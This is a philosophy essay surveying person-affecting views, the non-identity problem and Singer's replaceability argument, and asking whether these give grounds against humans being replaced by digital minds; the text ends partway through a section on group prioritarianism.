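# Person-affecting views and the replaceability argument as grounds against replacing humans with AI

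## Why existing people might count and possible people might not

Person-affecting views are positions in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and who they will be. They hold that morality concerns how acts affect particular people, so we have reason to make people happy but no need to create happy people. Their main rival is the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whoever has it. The replaceability argument concerns the ethics of killing. According to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, creating a new animal with an equally good life can make up for the painless killing of some animals, but not for the killing of a being aware of its own future. Philosophers developed both ideas while thinking about parents, farm animals and distant generations, but they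 now also bear on whether humans should let digital minds replace them. Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware, and they are assumed here to have experiences or interests that matter morally.

Some people would welcome AI replacing humans. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) describes an invitation-only New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Dan Faggella, asked the audience whether humans should step aside if AI could spread consciousness and bliss much further than they can.

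### Three ways to replace people

Digital minds could replace humans in very different ways. Someone might kill people and give their resources to digital minds, or leave people alive but take the energy, land or medical care they need. Humans might also have fewer children, then none, and digital minds would take over what the last generation leaves behind. This gradual replacement has no victims in the ordinary sense, because nobody is killed or deprived, so the only remaining question is whether the absence of humans is itself bad.

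Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. On equivalence views, all the badness lies in the process, so there is nothing bad about humanity dwindling because everyone freely chooses not to have children. On further-loss views, the condition is bad too. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong in celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But Sidgwick was counting total well-being, and it makes no difference to the total whether the well-being belongs to humans or machines. On his theory, human extinction would be the right choice if digital minds would have more well-being than the missing children would have had.

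For example, a stock of resources might either give a living person 40 more years, each worth 1 unit of well-being, or support ten new digital minds with 40 units each. The total view favors creating the minds, because 400 units is more than 40. The narrow person-affecting view counts only effects on those who exist or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this view, creating the minds deprives the living person of 40 units and produces no gain that counts, while not creating them harms nobody, because they would never exist. The narrow view therefore favors the living person, and it would do so even if the resources could support ten million minds.

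If the 40 units went instead to a human child nobody has yet conceived, the total view would still compare 400 with 40. The narrow view would count neither benefit, since neither the child nor the digital minds need ever exist. The narrow view protected the living person because she already existed, not because she was human.

### Whose happiness has increased?

The narrow view's argument for giving no weight to possible people goes back to Jan Narveson. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) defended utilitarianism against the charge that it obliges people to produce as many happy children as possible. He read the classical doctrine as "everyone should be as happy as possible", which is logically a conditional meaning that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. This does not require anyone to create more people. Narveson set aside indirect effects,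 such as a child's contribution to the happiness of parents or neighbours, and asked only whether the child's own happiness could be a reason to have the child.

Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join it. The average happiness of Fervians will rise, but no Fervian has reason to celebrate, because the king has changed who counts as a Fervian without making any of them happier. Narveson finds the same mistake in the claim that a happy baby increases the general happiness. Leaving indirect effects aside, existing people are as happy as before. The baby is happy, but not happier than before it existed, because it had no level of happiness then. So nobody's happiness has increased, and someone who never exists misses nothing.

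A defender of the total view can accept all this, because the view claims only that the world with the extra happy person is better, not that anybody becomes happier. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, had admitted to preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy ones. Narveson replied that this was a matter of taste, because every moral reason has to arise on somebody's account. He compared creating happiness to making promises, since we have a duty to keep the promises we make but no duty to make as many as possible. The comparison works if happiness matters only because people need it, but not if happiness is worth having in the world for its own sake. Narveson assumed the first view as part of what utilitarianism means. The argument depends on this premise, which Fervia does not establish.

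Narveson later gave the position its slogan in *Moral problems of population* (1973): "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The economist and philosopher John Broome thought the slogan succinctly stated our most common intuition, which he named the intuition of neutrality, and Broome (2005) admitted that he shared it. Narveson had already concluded in 1967 that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without, and so that there is no duty to keep humanity going for its own sake. He could think of only one case in which people might have a duty to have children, which was if the existing population would suffer unless it grew. A last generation with nobody to look after it might be such a case, though the duty would be weaker if capable machines could provide the care.

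The conclusion still has defenders. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that human extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best for each person who does or will exist. Narveson himself later changed his view slightly. In *Population and Having Children Now*, written half a century after his first paper, when he was no longer a utilitarian, he still denied that parents benefit a child by creating it. But he granted that the existence of people with good lives is a good thing and, so far as it goes, a reason to have them, though he still denied that it grounds a duty to do so.

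### The miserable child

Almost everyone thinks a couple should not conceive if they know that any child they have will live a short life of severe pain with nothing to offset it. If possible people do not count, this judgment is hard to explain. Narveson's reasoning also applies to suffering, since if existing cannot make the baby happier, it cannot make the baby more miserable either. If the ten digital minds in the resource example had lives of torment at minus 40 units each, a strict narrow view would still count those lives as zero.

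McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, gave the name "the Asymmetry" to the ordinary conviction that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be worse than no life at all, but at most a weak reason to create someone whose life would be worth living. McMahan observed that Narveson's theory explains why we have no reason to create a happy child, but not why we have a reason not to create a miserable one.

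Narveson tried to use the logical form of our duties to explain why it is wrong to have a miserable child but not wrong to leave a happy child unconceived. Take the duty to relieve suffering, in the form "for every person, if that person suffers, relieve the suffering". A couple who have no child cannot breach it, because no child of theirs is suffering. A couple who knowingly have a child in incurable pain do breach it, because their child suffers and they could have prevented it. Leaving a happy child unconceived breaches no duty to make people happy, because there is no such child to make happy. But Narveson noticed that, by the same reasoning, a duty to make everyone as happy as possible would forbid having any child who will foreseeably fall short of that, which is nearly any child. He took this as a reason to doubt that there is such a duty.

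McMahan suspected that the distinction really rests on a different thought, that an act is wrong only if there is, or will be, someone with a complaint. A miserable child could complain of having been created, whereas no one is there to complain when a happy child is not created. But the miserable child's complaint must be that existence is bad for them, and if existence can be bad for that child, it is hard to deny that it can be good for a happy one. In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan developed this into what he called the Symmetry Argument: if creating a miserable person harms that person, creating a happy person benefits that person, and since there is generally a reason to benefit people, there is a reason to create happy people. He argued that we cannot avoid this argument by appealing to rights, because an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights.

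Johann Frick develops Narveson's comparison with promises. In *Making people happy, not making happy people* (2014) and *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), he argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. We have no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them, but we do have a reason not to make a promise we are sure to break. Likewise, on this account, the moral requirement is that whoever exists should have a good life. Having no child meets this requirement as fully as having a happy one, and only having a miserable child violates it. Bykvist and Campbell criticise Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025), but they consider it more plausible than earlier ones. Frick can agree with McMahan that existence may be good for someone without accepting that this gives us a reason to create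 them, because he denies that the general reason to benefit people extends to creating people who would benefit. The disagreement has narrowed to that principle, and I see nothing in the case of the miserable child that settles it.

### Who counts

The phrase "existing people" can be defined in more than one way. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* sorts the options by whom they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare does not count in the usual way.

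Presentism is the simple view that only people alive now count. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who shaped this field, gave a case that refutes it. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), he imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child's injury plainly matters, although the child does not exist when the glass is left.

Necessitarianism counts only people who exist or will exist whatever the agent chooses. This is the narrow view of the resource example, and Singer calls its utilitarian form the prior existence view. It gives the right answer about the glass if the child would have existed anyway, but few future people meet that condition. McMahan points out that he would never have existed if his mother had picked a different university, and that a large social policy changes who meets whom and when couples conceive, so that eventually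 virtually everyone alive would not have existed without it. For most large decisions about AI, the humans of the twenty-third century are therefore merely possible people, like the digital minds that might replace them.

Actualism is the intuitive view that only those who do or will in fact exist count. It cannot guide a choice that determines who will exist, because whichever option we choose turns out to be right. If we create the ten digital minds, they are actual, so their 400 units count and creating them was right. If we refuse, they never exist, so only the living person's 40 units count and refusing was right.

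Views also differ on whether people may make existing people worse off to create extra lives. On the views Thornley calls hard, nobody may create happy people if doing so makes those who already count worse off, so the living person keeps her 40 years. On soft views, creating them is never a duty but may be permissible if the new lives are good enough. A soft view would therefore mean that humans have no duty to give way to digital minds, but it would not forbid someone else from making them give way. Hard views offer firmer protection but have a drawback. If scratching one's finger were the only way to secure countless wonderful future lives, a hard view would, other considerations aside, forbid scratching it.

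### The non-identity problem and the wide view

Who comes into existence depends on when conception happens, and this causes a further difficulty even where nobody's life is bad. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) describes Clare, who can conceive now and have a child who will die of a disease at forty, or wait two months and have a child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she waits, a different egg and sperm will meet and a different person will exist, so waiting would not give the first child another forty years. That child has a life well worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so conceiving now is worse for nobody. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for someone, Clare does nothing wrong by conceiving now. The same is true of a society that picks a cheap energy policy that causes floods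 and heat waves centuries later, provided the policy also changes who lives then.

Parfit replied by widening the person-affecting idea. On the wide view, causing someone to exist with a good life can be good for that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. He called this an existential benefit. The child who lives to forty receives one, but the child who would have lived to eighty would have received a greater one, so Clare should wait. The wide view also explains what is wrong with creating a miserable child, since a wretched life is bad for whoever has it.

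If existence can benefit people, creating them is no longer neutral. The ten digital minds stand to gain 400 units, and the living person loses the protection of having that gain counted as zero. Parfit did not simply return to the total view, however. His preferred principle considers both the sum of benefits and how much each person receives, and he judged it better for Tom to live to eighty than for Tom and Dick to live to forty each, although the sums are equal. Suppose the living person in the example is forty. If that person gets the resources, one person has a life of 80 units. If the digital minds get them, eleven beings have 40 each, or 440 in total. The human option is twice as good per person, but the digital option has five and a half times the sum. Parfit did not say how to weigh the two measures against each other, and left open even the milder choice between a population at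 level 100 and one twice as large at level 75. If a digital mind would have a far better life than any human, the measures would not conflict, because the digital option would be better on both.

One way to give living people priority is to discount the interests of possible people. In the example, the discount would have to exceed nine-tenths to favour the living person, and McMahan thinks any such general discount is mistaken. If possible people counted for half, sparing an existing person 55 units of suffering would be more important than preventing the creation of a child whose life would contain a net 100 units of it, which seems backwards. He prefers to appeal to partiality, on the grounds that people may favour those with whom they have some relation when giving benefits, though not when inflicting harm. Parfit likewise allowed that it may be right to give a smaller benefit to someone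 alive now, as it may be right to save one's own child instead of several strangers, but he insisted that the outcome is then worse. Such a priority could protect the living person's 40 years, but it would not make a world where humans are kept better than one where they are replaced. McMahan also concedes that large enough benefits to new people could outweigh lesser losses to existing ones.

### When one person becomes two

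Thornley objects to the distinction itself between existing and extra people. Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and place each half in a replica of her body. Two people, Lefty and Righty, wake up. Both have her memories and character, and both continue her stream of consciousness. If nobody operates, Anna's life is worth 80. If the surgeons split her, her life before the operation is worth 70, and Lefty's and Righty's lives after it are worth 100 each. Are Lefty and Righty extra people?

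If they are, a hard person-affecting view forbids the operation because Anna gets 70 instead of 80. That seems perverse, since the view would block what is better for Anna, the one person it is meant to protect. If only Lefty had survived, Anna would have kept everything that matters in survival and gained a wonderful continuation, and it is hard to see how Righty surviving too could turn this into a loss.

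Counting each successor at half weight does not help. Thornley compares Anna's undivided life of 80 with two splits. In the first, Anna has 10 and her successors, Lefty and Righty, have 90 and 10. This looks better for her than 80, since Lefty's life alone would bring her total to 100. In the second, Anna has 10 and each successor has 60. This looks better still, since the total is higher and more equally distributed. But half weights give the second split only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, and so favour leaving Anna undivided.

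If Lefty and Righty are not extra, their welfare counts in full, and the problems of the total view return. We could then have to split people with wonderful lives into huge numbers of successors whose lives are barely worth living, because the successors' welfare would add up to more. For the same reason, we could have to create a new successor rather than help someone who is suffering now. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views lose most of their advantage over impersonal ones, on which well-being gives reasons regardless of whose life it occurs in.

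A defender can reject the adding-up, or deny that people must always do what is best. Both replies are reasonable, but someone who accepts the total view's ranking of outcomes can give them too, to avoid sacrificing the living person for 400 units. A defender can also question whether Anna's relation to her two successors preserves all that matters to her, and much of the argument depends on whether it does. The operation is imaginary for humans, but copying a file might achieve the same result for a digital mind. If the copies inherit the original's standing as someone who already exists, a view that gives no weight to new minds would still have to give the copies full weight.

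## Singer on why animals can be replaced and persons cannot

The replaceability argument began as a defence of eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because nobody would breed pigs if nobody ate them. Delon (2016), in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, traces the argument back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism. Bentham held in 1789 that people are better off for eating animals and the animals are none the worse for being dead. Henry Salt, an early advocate of animal rights, called the argument "the logic of the larder". He replied, much as Narveson later did about babies, that never existing cannot be good or bad for anyone. Singer agreed with Salt in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), but changed his mind while writing *Practical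 Ethics* (1979) because Parfit's early work on the non-identity problem had persuaded him that an act can be wrong without harming anyone in particular.

Singer (2011) sets out the replaceability argument in *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills an animal that has had a pleasant life, and breeds another that will have as much pleasure as the first would have had if it had lived. If the new animal's pleasure counts, it makes up for the loss. The argument therefore depends on the total view, since anyone who counts only beings that will exist anyway has no reason to count the second animal. On the total view, Singer wrote, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles, and breaking one does not matter if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warned against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure,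 unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from a conscious being.

Singer thought the replaceability argument did little to justify eating meat. It cannot justify factory farming, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden to them than a benefit. It may also imply that we should eliminate almost all humans. If it is good to create happy life, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can, and it could hold far more small animals, such as mice, than people. To avoid this conclusion, meat eaters would need a reason to prefer happy people to happy mice. But the argument would then no longer support eating meat, because most land can feed more people if farmers grow plants on it. The case for replacing humans with digital minds has the same form as the case for replacing them with mice.

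### What a person loses

In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer suggested applying the total view to beings that are not self-conscious and the prior existence view to those that are. Persson (1995) notes in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* that Singer dropped this suggestion in the second edition because he now thought preference utilitarianism could separate the two groups by itself. Preference utilitarians hold that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, counting everyone's equally. Killing someone who wants to go on living thwarts that preference, but a being with no idea of its own future has no such preference.

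Singer explained the difference by comparing death with sleep. An animal that is conscious but not aware of itself as existing over time expects nothing when it falls asleep, and when it wakes it does not know that it existed before. If someone killed it in its sleep and a similar animal came into existence in its place, nothing in the animals' awareness would distinguish this from one animal sleeping and waking. Singer concluded that for such beings, birth and death cancel each other out. A person, however, has desires about the future, such as to finish a degree, to have children or just to stay alive. Someone else's birth does not fulfil those desires, so, in Singer's words, "death inflicts a loss for which the birth of another is insufficient compensation".

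Some animals may be persons in Singer's sense and newborn infants are not, so this boundary differs from the one between species. Singer accepted that if replaceability holds for animals, it must also hold for humans at a similar mental level. He imagined parents who order a clone of their child as a future organ donor. Technicians alter the clone's genes so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's, and it lives happily until someone kills it humanely for its organs. The proceeds pay for the next generation of clones. Stephen's remark fits the clones as well as the pig, since they would never have existed without the demand for organs. Anyone who accepts the argument for pigs but rejects it for clones seems to favour humans merely for being human.

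The clones' suffering would still count, as any sentient being's does, but they would have no personal interest in continuing to live. According to McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, people publicly vilified Singer because he extended the claim to human foetuses and newborn infants.

The boundary is not sharp either. The philosopher Lori Gruen objected that a cow walking towards greener grass already has a desire about the future, which will go unfulfilled if someone painlessly kills her on the way. Singer conceded that awareness of the future is a matter of degree, and that the wrongness of killing should vary with it. Killing a being that looks only a short way into its own future would still be wrong, but less seriously so than killing one that looks years ahead.

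### Hart's challenge and the moral ledger

The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart reviewed the first edition and doubted that preferences could make persons irreplaceable. Preference utilitarians aim to maximise overall satisfaction, and they already allow other people's preferences to outweigh one person's wish to live. So, he asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" If a newly created person would want to live just as strongly and would get more of what she wanted, replacing someone with her would increase total satisfaction.

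Singer answered that satisfying a preference someone already has is different from creating a preference in order to satisfy it. A thirsty person has a reason to want water, but people do not make themselves thirsty because water is plentiful. They may take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but only because this brings more pleasure, which they already wanted. Singer concluded that creating and satisfying a preference is in itself neither good nor bad. He compared creating a preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it to cancelling the debit. On this debit view, killing a person leaves her debits uncancelled, and a new person, however satisfied, brings no credit to offset them.

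The debit view also explains the asymmetry, because a miserable child's frustrated preferences leave a debit, while a happy child's satisfied preferences leave none. But nobody satisfies every preference. Suppose a girl will have 1,000 equally strong preferences in her life and satisfy 990 of them. The other ten leave a debit, and the 990 contribute nothing to offset it, so on this view it would have been better if she had never been born. Singer saw that the view implies the same about everyone.

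To escape this conclusion, Singer compared a universe that never contains sentient life with a "Peopled Universe" of several billion self-aware beings. They have love, friendship and meaningful work, and make art as good as Shakespeare's or Mozart's, but they die with some desires unsatisfied. Singer found it obvious that the Peopled Universe is better, though he could not prove it to someone who disagreed. The debit view does not support this judgment, so he added a kind of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences. It might consist of pleasure alone, or of love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty as well. The value of this kind in a child's life could then make up for the debits. Singer admitted that this left him with two kinds of value and no clear way to proceed when they conflict.

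They clash whenever killing a person would make room for good new lives. In 2011 Singer answered online critics of the chapter, and two of his answers are hard to reconcile. Mark Bernstein had asked how a preference utilitarian could object to someone killing him to make way for a clone whose preferences would be better satisfied. Singer replied with the debit view: satisfying the clone's preferences would only cancel the debits that came with creating it. But when Leslie Francis argued that credits can outweigh debits, Singer agreed. He said he had meant only that a new life as good as the old one does not make up for killing. He had not shown that killing a being to replace it with one that would have a much better life could never be justified.

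On the debit view alone, creating even the best new life earns no credit, so any credit must come from value that does not depend on preferences. Conceding that such value exists leaves a large gap in the defence of persons against replacement by digital minds, because the case for creating those minds is that their lives would be much better than ours.

### How many new lives outweigh one person?

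McMahan turns the clash into a dilemma. If preferences take absolute priority, no amount of preference-independent value can outweigh a frustrated preference. No number of new lives can then outweigh one person's wish to live, but having children is also wrong, because even all the joys of a child's life cannot outweigh the preferences that will inevitably be frustrated in it. If preferences do not take absolute priority, people may have children. But then the good in enough new lives would also outweigh an existing person's wish to go on living, though it might take more than one new life.

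McMahan gives no figures, but we can use those from the resource example, where the living person stands to lose 40 units. Suppose we count her loss 100 times as heavily as the same amount of good in a new life, so that it weighs 4,000. Ten digital minds with 40 units each would contribute only 400, so she would keep her resources. A hundred would contribute 4,000, which is a tie, and 101 would contribute 4,040, enough to outweigh her loss. Raising the weight to a million would only raise the number of minds required to just over a million.

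Fewer new lives are needed if each one is better. If each mind had 400 units instead of 40, eleven would be enough to outweigh the person's loss at the original weight. In general, if *w* is the weight, *L* the person's loss and *g* the good in each new life, the new lives outweigh the loss once their number exceeds *wL/g*. A large weight therefore protects people well when the alternative is a few more babies, but much less if someone can cheaply run millions of digital minds.

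McMahan suggests how Singer could avoid condemning procreation. Singer could give priority only to the preferences of those who exist or will exist anyway, and treat the reasons to create good lives and avoid creating miserable ones as impersonal. A future child's frustrated preferences would then no longer have priority over the joys of her life. But McMahan points out that a purely utilitarian version would still permit killing an innocent person to create enough well-off new individuals, or even a large number of well-off animals. Giving existing preferences absolute priority would prevent this, but it would have the same drawback as a hard person-affecting view, since an existing person's slightest wish would outrank any number of wonderful future lives.

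McMahan also rejects the debit view itself, because he thinks thirst is a misleading example. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, distinguished conditional desires, which matter only if one is going to stay alive, from categorical desires, which give one a reason to stay alive. The desire for water is usually conditional, while an ambition to write a novel may be categorical. People begin life without any desires and develop categorical ones as they mature. If fulfilling these only cancelled a debit, preferences could make a life bad but never good. So McMahan holds that creating and satisfying a categorical desire must be a positive good for whoever has it, whether that person already existed or is newly created, and if he is right, Hart's challenge still stands.

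Singer could reply that writing the novel is good because of the joy and the achievement, whose value he counts as independent of preferences. But then, on his account, a new life could replace most of what is good in a person's life.

Some philosophers are more hopeful that utilitarians can avoid replaceability. In a review of the 2015 collection *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, Sebo reports that Shelly Kagan accepts replaceability for animals without future-directed interests but thinks preference utilitarians can avoid it for persons. In the same book, Tatjana Višak argues that utilitarians can reject it for all sentient beings by adopting a person-affecting theory.

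### What the non-identity problem does not show

Singer had used Parfit's cases to support the view that animals are replaceable. A woman who, like Clare, does not wait so that she can conceive a healthier child seems to do as much wrong as one who refuses a harmless pill that would cure her foetus. Singer inferred that we should give weight to the interests of those who would exist if we chose to create them, which brought him closer to accepting replaceability.

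McMahan objects that one child will exist whether or not the woman waits to conceive, whereas replacement creates a being when otherwise none would have been created. On Parfit's view, ensuring that someone who will live to 80 is born, instead of a different person who will live to 60, matters as much as saving a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Both choices secure an extra 20 years. Similarly, saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 and creating an additional person who will live to 60 both secure 60 years, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that the reasons for each are equally strong, and Parfit never claimed that they were. Parfit's cases count against the prior existence view, but one can accept everything he inferred from them and still deny that creating a new animal makes up for killing an existing one.

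### Interests and constraints

McMahan defends a more limited version of replaceability. He thinks the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely their mind now is connected with their mind then. Memories, beliefs, desires and character connect an adult to her future self, but a newborn has little more than continuity of consciousness connecting it to the adult it may become, so its interest in living on is weak. McMahan accepts replacing a foetus or newborn with another child in some circumstances, particularly when a congenital condition would make the first child's life unusually short or poor and it is not feasible for both to live. He still gives newborns more protection than Singer does, because he thinks killing a newborn frustrates its own interest in living on.

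Persons normally have a far stronger interest in living, and McMahan holds that satisfying it matters substantially more than producing the same benefit by creating someone. This rules out nearly every exchange of one person for another, but he admits that enough new people could outweigh that interest. He therefore adds a constraint against harming or killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. Such a constraint can forbid an act that would lead to a better outcome, so utilitarians cannot accept it as a basic principle. McMahan counts the problem of numbers among his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism.

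McMahan concedes that replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, and suggests it may be enough if this is never permissible in practice. That assurance is convincing for parents and farmers, who will never have to choose between one life and a trillion much better ones. It is weaker for people who might one day create digital minds on that scale, because McMahan does not say how extreme the conditions would have to be.

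### Singer changes his theory

Singer had given up preference utilitarianism by the time McMahan's critique appeared. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, recalls that his doubts began around the publisher's deadline for the 2011 edition, and offers this as his excuse for its awkward combination of values. He says that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties". While writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he came to think that the most defensible form of utilitarianism was hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter. He declined to answer his critics in detail and invited younger philosophers to do so.

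For a hedonist, a person's wish to go on living does not count in itself, so Singer can no longer appeal to it to exempt persons. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes the 2014 book's statement that the distinction between self-aware beings and others is "not intrinsically significant" for a hedonist. Killing humans is generally worse than killing animals for indirect reasons, because it causes more grief to those close to the victim and more fear among others. These reasons apply to killing individuals in a society that continues, but if everyone died at once and without warning, nobody would have been afraid or been left to grieve.

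Zuolo concludes that replaceability follows even more clearly from the hedonist account. Delon thinks replaceability applies to persons too, though their rich lives and the side effects of killing them make them harder to replace. McMahan calls the book's three pages on the question "brief and inconclusive" and doubts that switching from preferences to pleasure makes any difference. Hedonists, like preference utilitarians, could still deny that anyone is replaceable if they counted only those who will exist anyway. But Singer had already judged that restriction inadequate in 2011 because of the non-identity problem.

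In a May 2023 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Singer considered Bernard Williams's case of aliens who are coming to Earth, might do away with humanity, and would be happier here than we are. Cowen (2023) said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied that he would, on certain conditions. The aliens would have to be wiser than humans, know how to make the world better for everyone, give human interests full weight, and be right that a better world required humans to go. Cowen then dropped the condition about wisdom and supposed only that the aliens were happier, with less stress and depression. Singer still took their side, because he felt no loyalty to his species above the general good. But he was assuming that human and alien happiness could be measured on a common scale, and said that if they couldn't, he might not know what to do.

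The case was about aliens, not AI, and in the same interview Singer agreed with Cowen that the language models of the time were not sentient. The aliens already exist, so someone who gives no weight to possible beings could also count their happiness and side with them. To favour digital minds that nobody has yet built, Singer would also have to count the happiness of beings whom people could decide not to create, as the total view does.

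## The case for replacing humans with digital minds, and the person-affecting reply

Singer's aliens already existed, but some philosophers think we have reason to create our own successors. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, they should let the human race die out and give its resources to those creatures.

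### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love. He also assumes that designers could leave out the faults evolution gave humans, such as ageing, unfulfillable desires and cruelty. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, so he thinks human lives are very unlikely to be close to the best possible.

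Shiller's moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should make future generations much better off whenever this requires a relatively small sacrifice from us, even if different people would exist as a result. He defends it by starting from the more widely accepted view that we should not make small gains for ourselves that leave future generations much worse off. Because of the non-identity problem, this must be a rule against choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, not against making particular people worse off. Shiller sees no way to accept that rule without also accepting that we should make small sacrifices to bring about the better-off population. He adds that most policies with large long-term effects do some harm, so if only harms counted, we could adopt almost none of them.

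The remaining premise is that artificial creatures that needed no organic material could use land and energy much more efficiently than humans do. Humans need a lot of food, space and property, and have turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. In his proposal, humanity would end over generations, as people had artificial children instead of biological ones or as each generation became much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not claim anyone has a duty to take part, and he allows that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. He concedes to readers who value diversity that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

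He also says where a sceptic might disagree. One could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. One could hold that humans have some value machines cannot replace, though the only candidate he mentions is naturalness, and he thinks treating that as a chief virtue is ad hoc. Or one could hold that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

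The narrow person-affecting view takes this last option. It gives no weight to the well-being of either the future humans or the artificial creatures, so it provides no reason to replace humans, and any harm to living people is a reason against doing so. Shiller's argument from harm to future generations will not persuade someone who already accepts that most of those generations do not count.

Shiller's argument is harder to reject for people with more moderate views. Many of them deny that we should create happy people but think that whoever exists should be as well off as possible, and Shiller points out that his principle could rest on this view. Suppose the next generation will contain a billion people whatever we do, and we can choose whether they are human or digital. Anyone who thinks Clare should wait two months to have a child with a longer life seems to have the same reason to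 choose the digital generation. Shiller's argument therefore does not depend on the total view, and Narveson's slogan is not enough to answer it.

### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They adapted the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose by it. Nozick meant the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think there are several ways to build digital minds like it.

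The simplest advantage of digital minds is that they can be copied. Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Digital minds may also need less energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware could also let a digital mind experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

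Digital minds might also enjoy more pleasure. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure, and designers could remove those limits. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designed mind could have pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

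If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, designers could create minds very easy to satisfy. For example, a mind might want only at least fourteen stars to exist. On Singer's debit view, creating and satisfying such a preference would achieve nothing. But the other routes do not depend on easy preferences, and Shulman and Bostrom think at least one of them is likely to work on most popular theories of well-being.

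Experts expect digital minds to become numerous before they have experiences of superhuman intensity. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimates suggested that within five years of that first creation, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. The sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, but he counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, so his figure is not an estimate of how many would feel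 anything.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the other 99.99%, because they think that neglecting such minds could be a moral catastrophe and that serving them naively could be a disaster for humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that even a tiny share would be worth a lot.

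AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking utilitarian influence in AI companies, objects that the compromise still puts AIs first, and that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. The total view does still slightly favour taking the last 0.01% from humans. Shulman and Bostrom support the compromise for other reasons: we may be wrong about ethics, people hold different values, and both sides do better by avoiding conflict. These are good reasons to aim for the compromise, but they don't settle what to do if it fails and only one side can survive.

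### One human for ten digital minds

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) looks for a theory that judges outcomes only by well-being and still opposes replacing humanity. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's well-being. He begins with a future population of 100 humans and replaces them one at a time, each with ten digital minds, until only digital minds are left. If each population is better than the one before, the all-digital population must be better than the original human one.

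To see how standard theories judge the swaps, suppose each human has 1 unit of well-being and each digital mind has 100. Prioritarians think benefits count for more when they go to those who are worse off. One way to model this is to add up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so that a digital mind counts for 10 instead of 100.

| Population | Total | Average | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
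| 100 humans | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 99 humans, 10 digital minds | 1,099 | about 10 | 199 |
| 50 humans, 500 digital minds | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 |
| 1,000 digital minds | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

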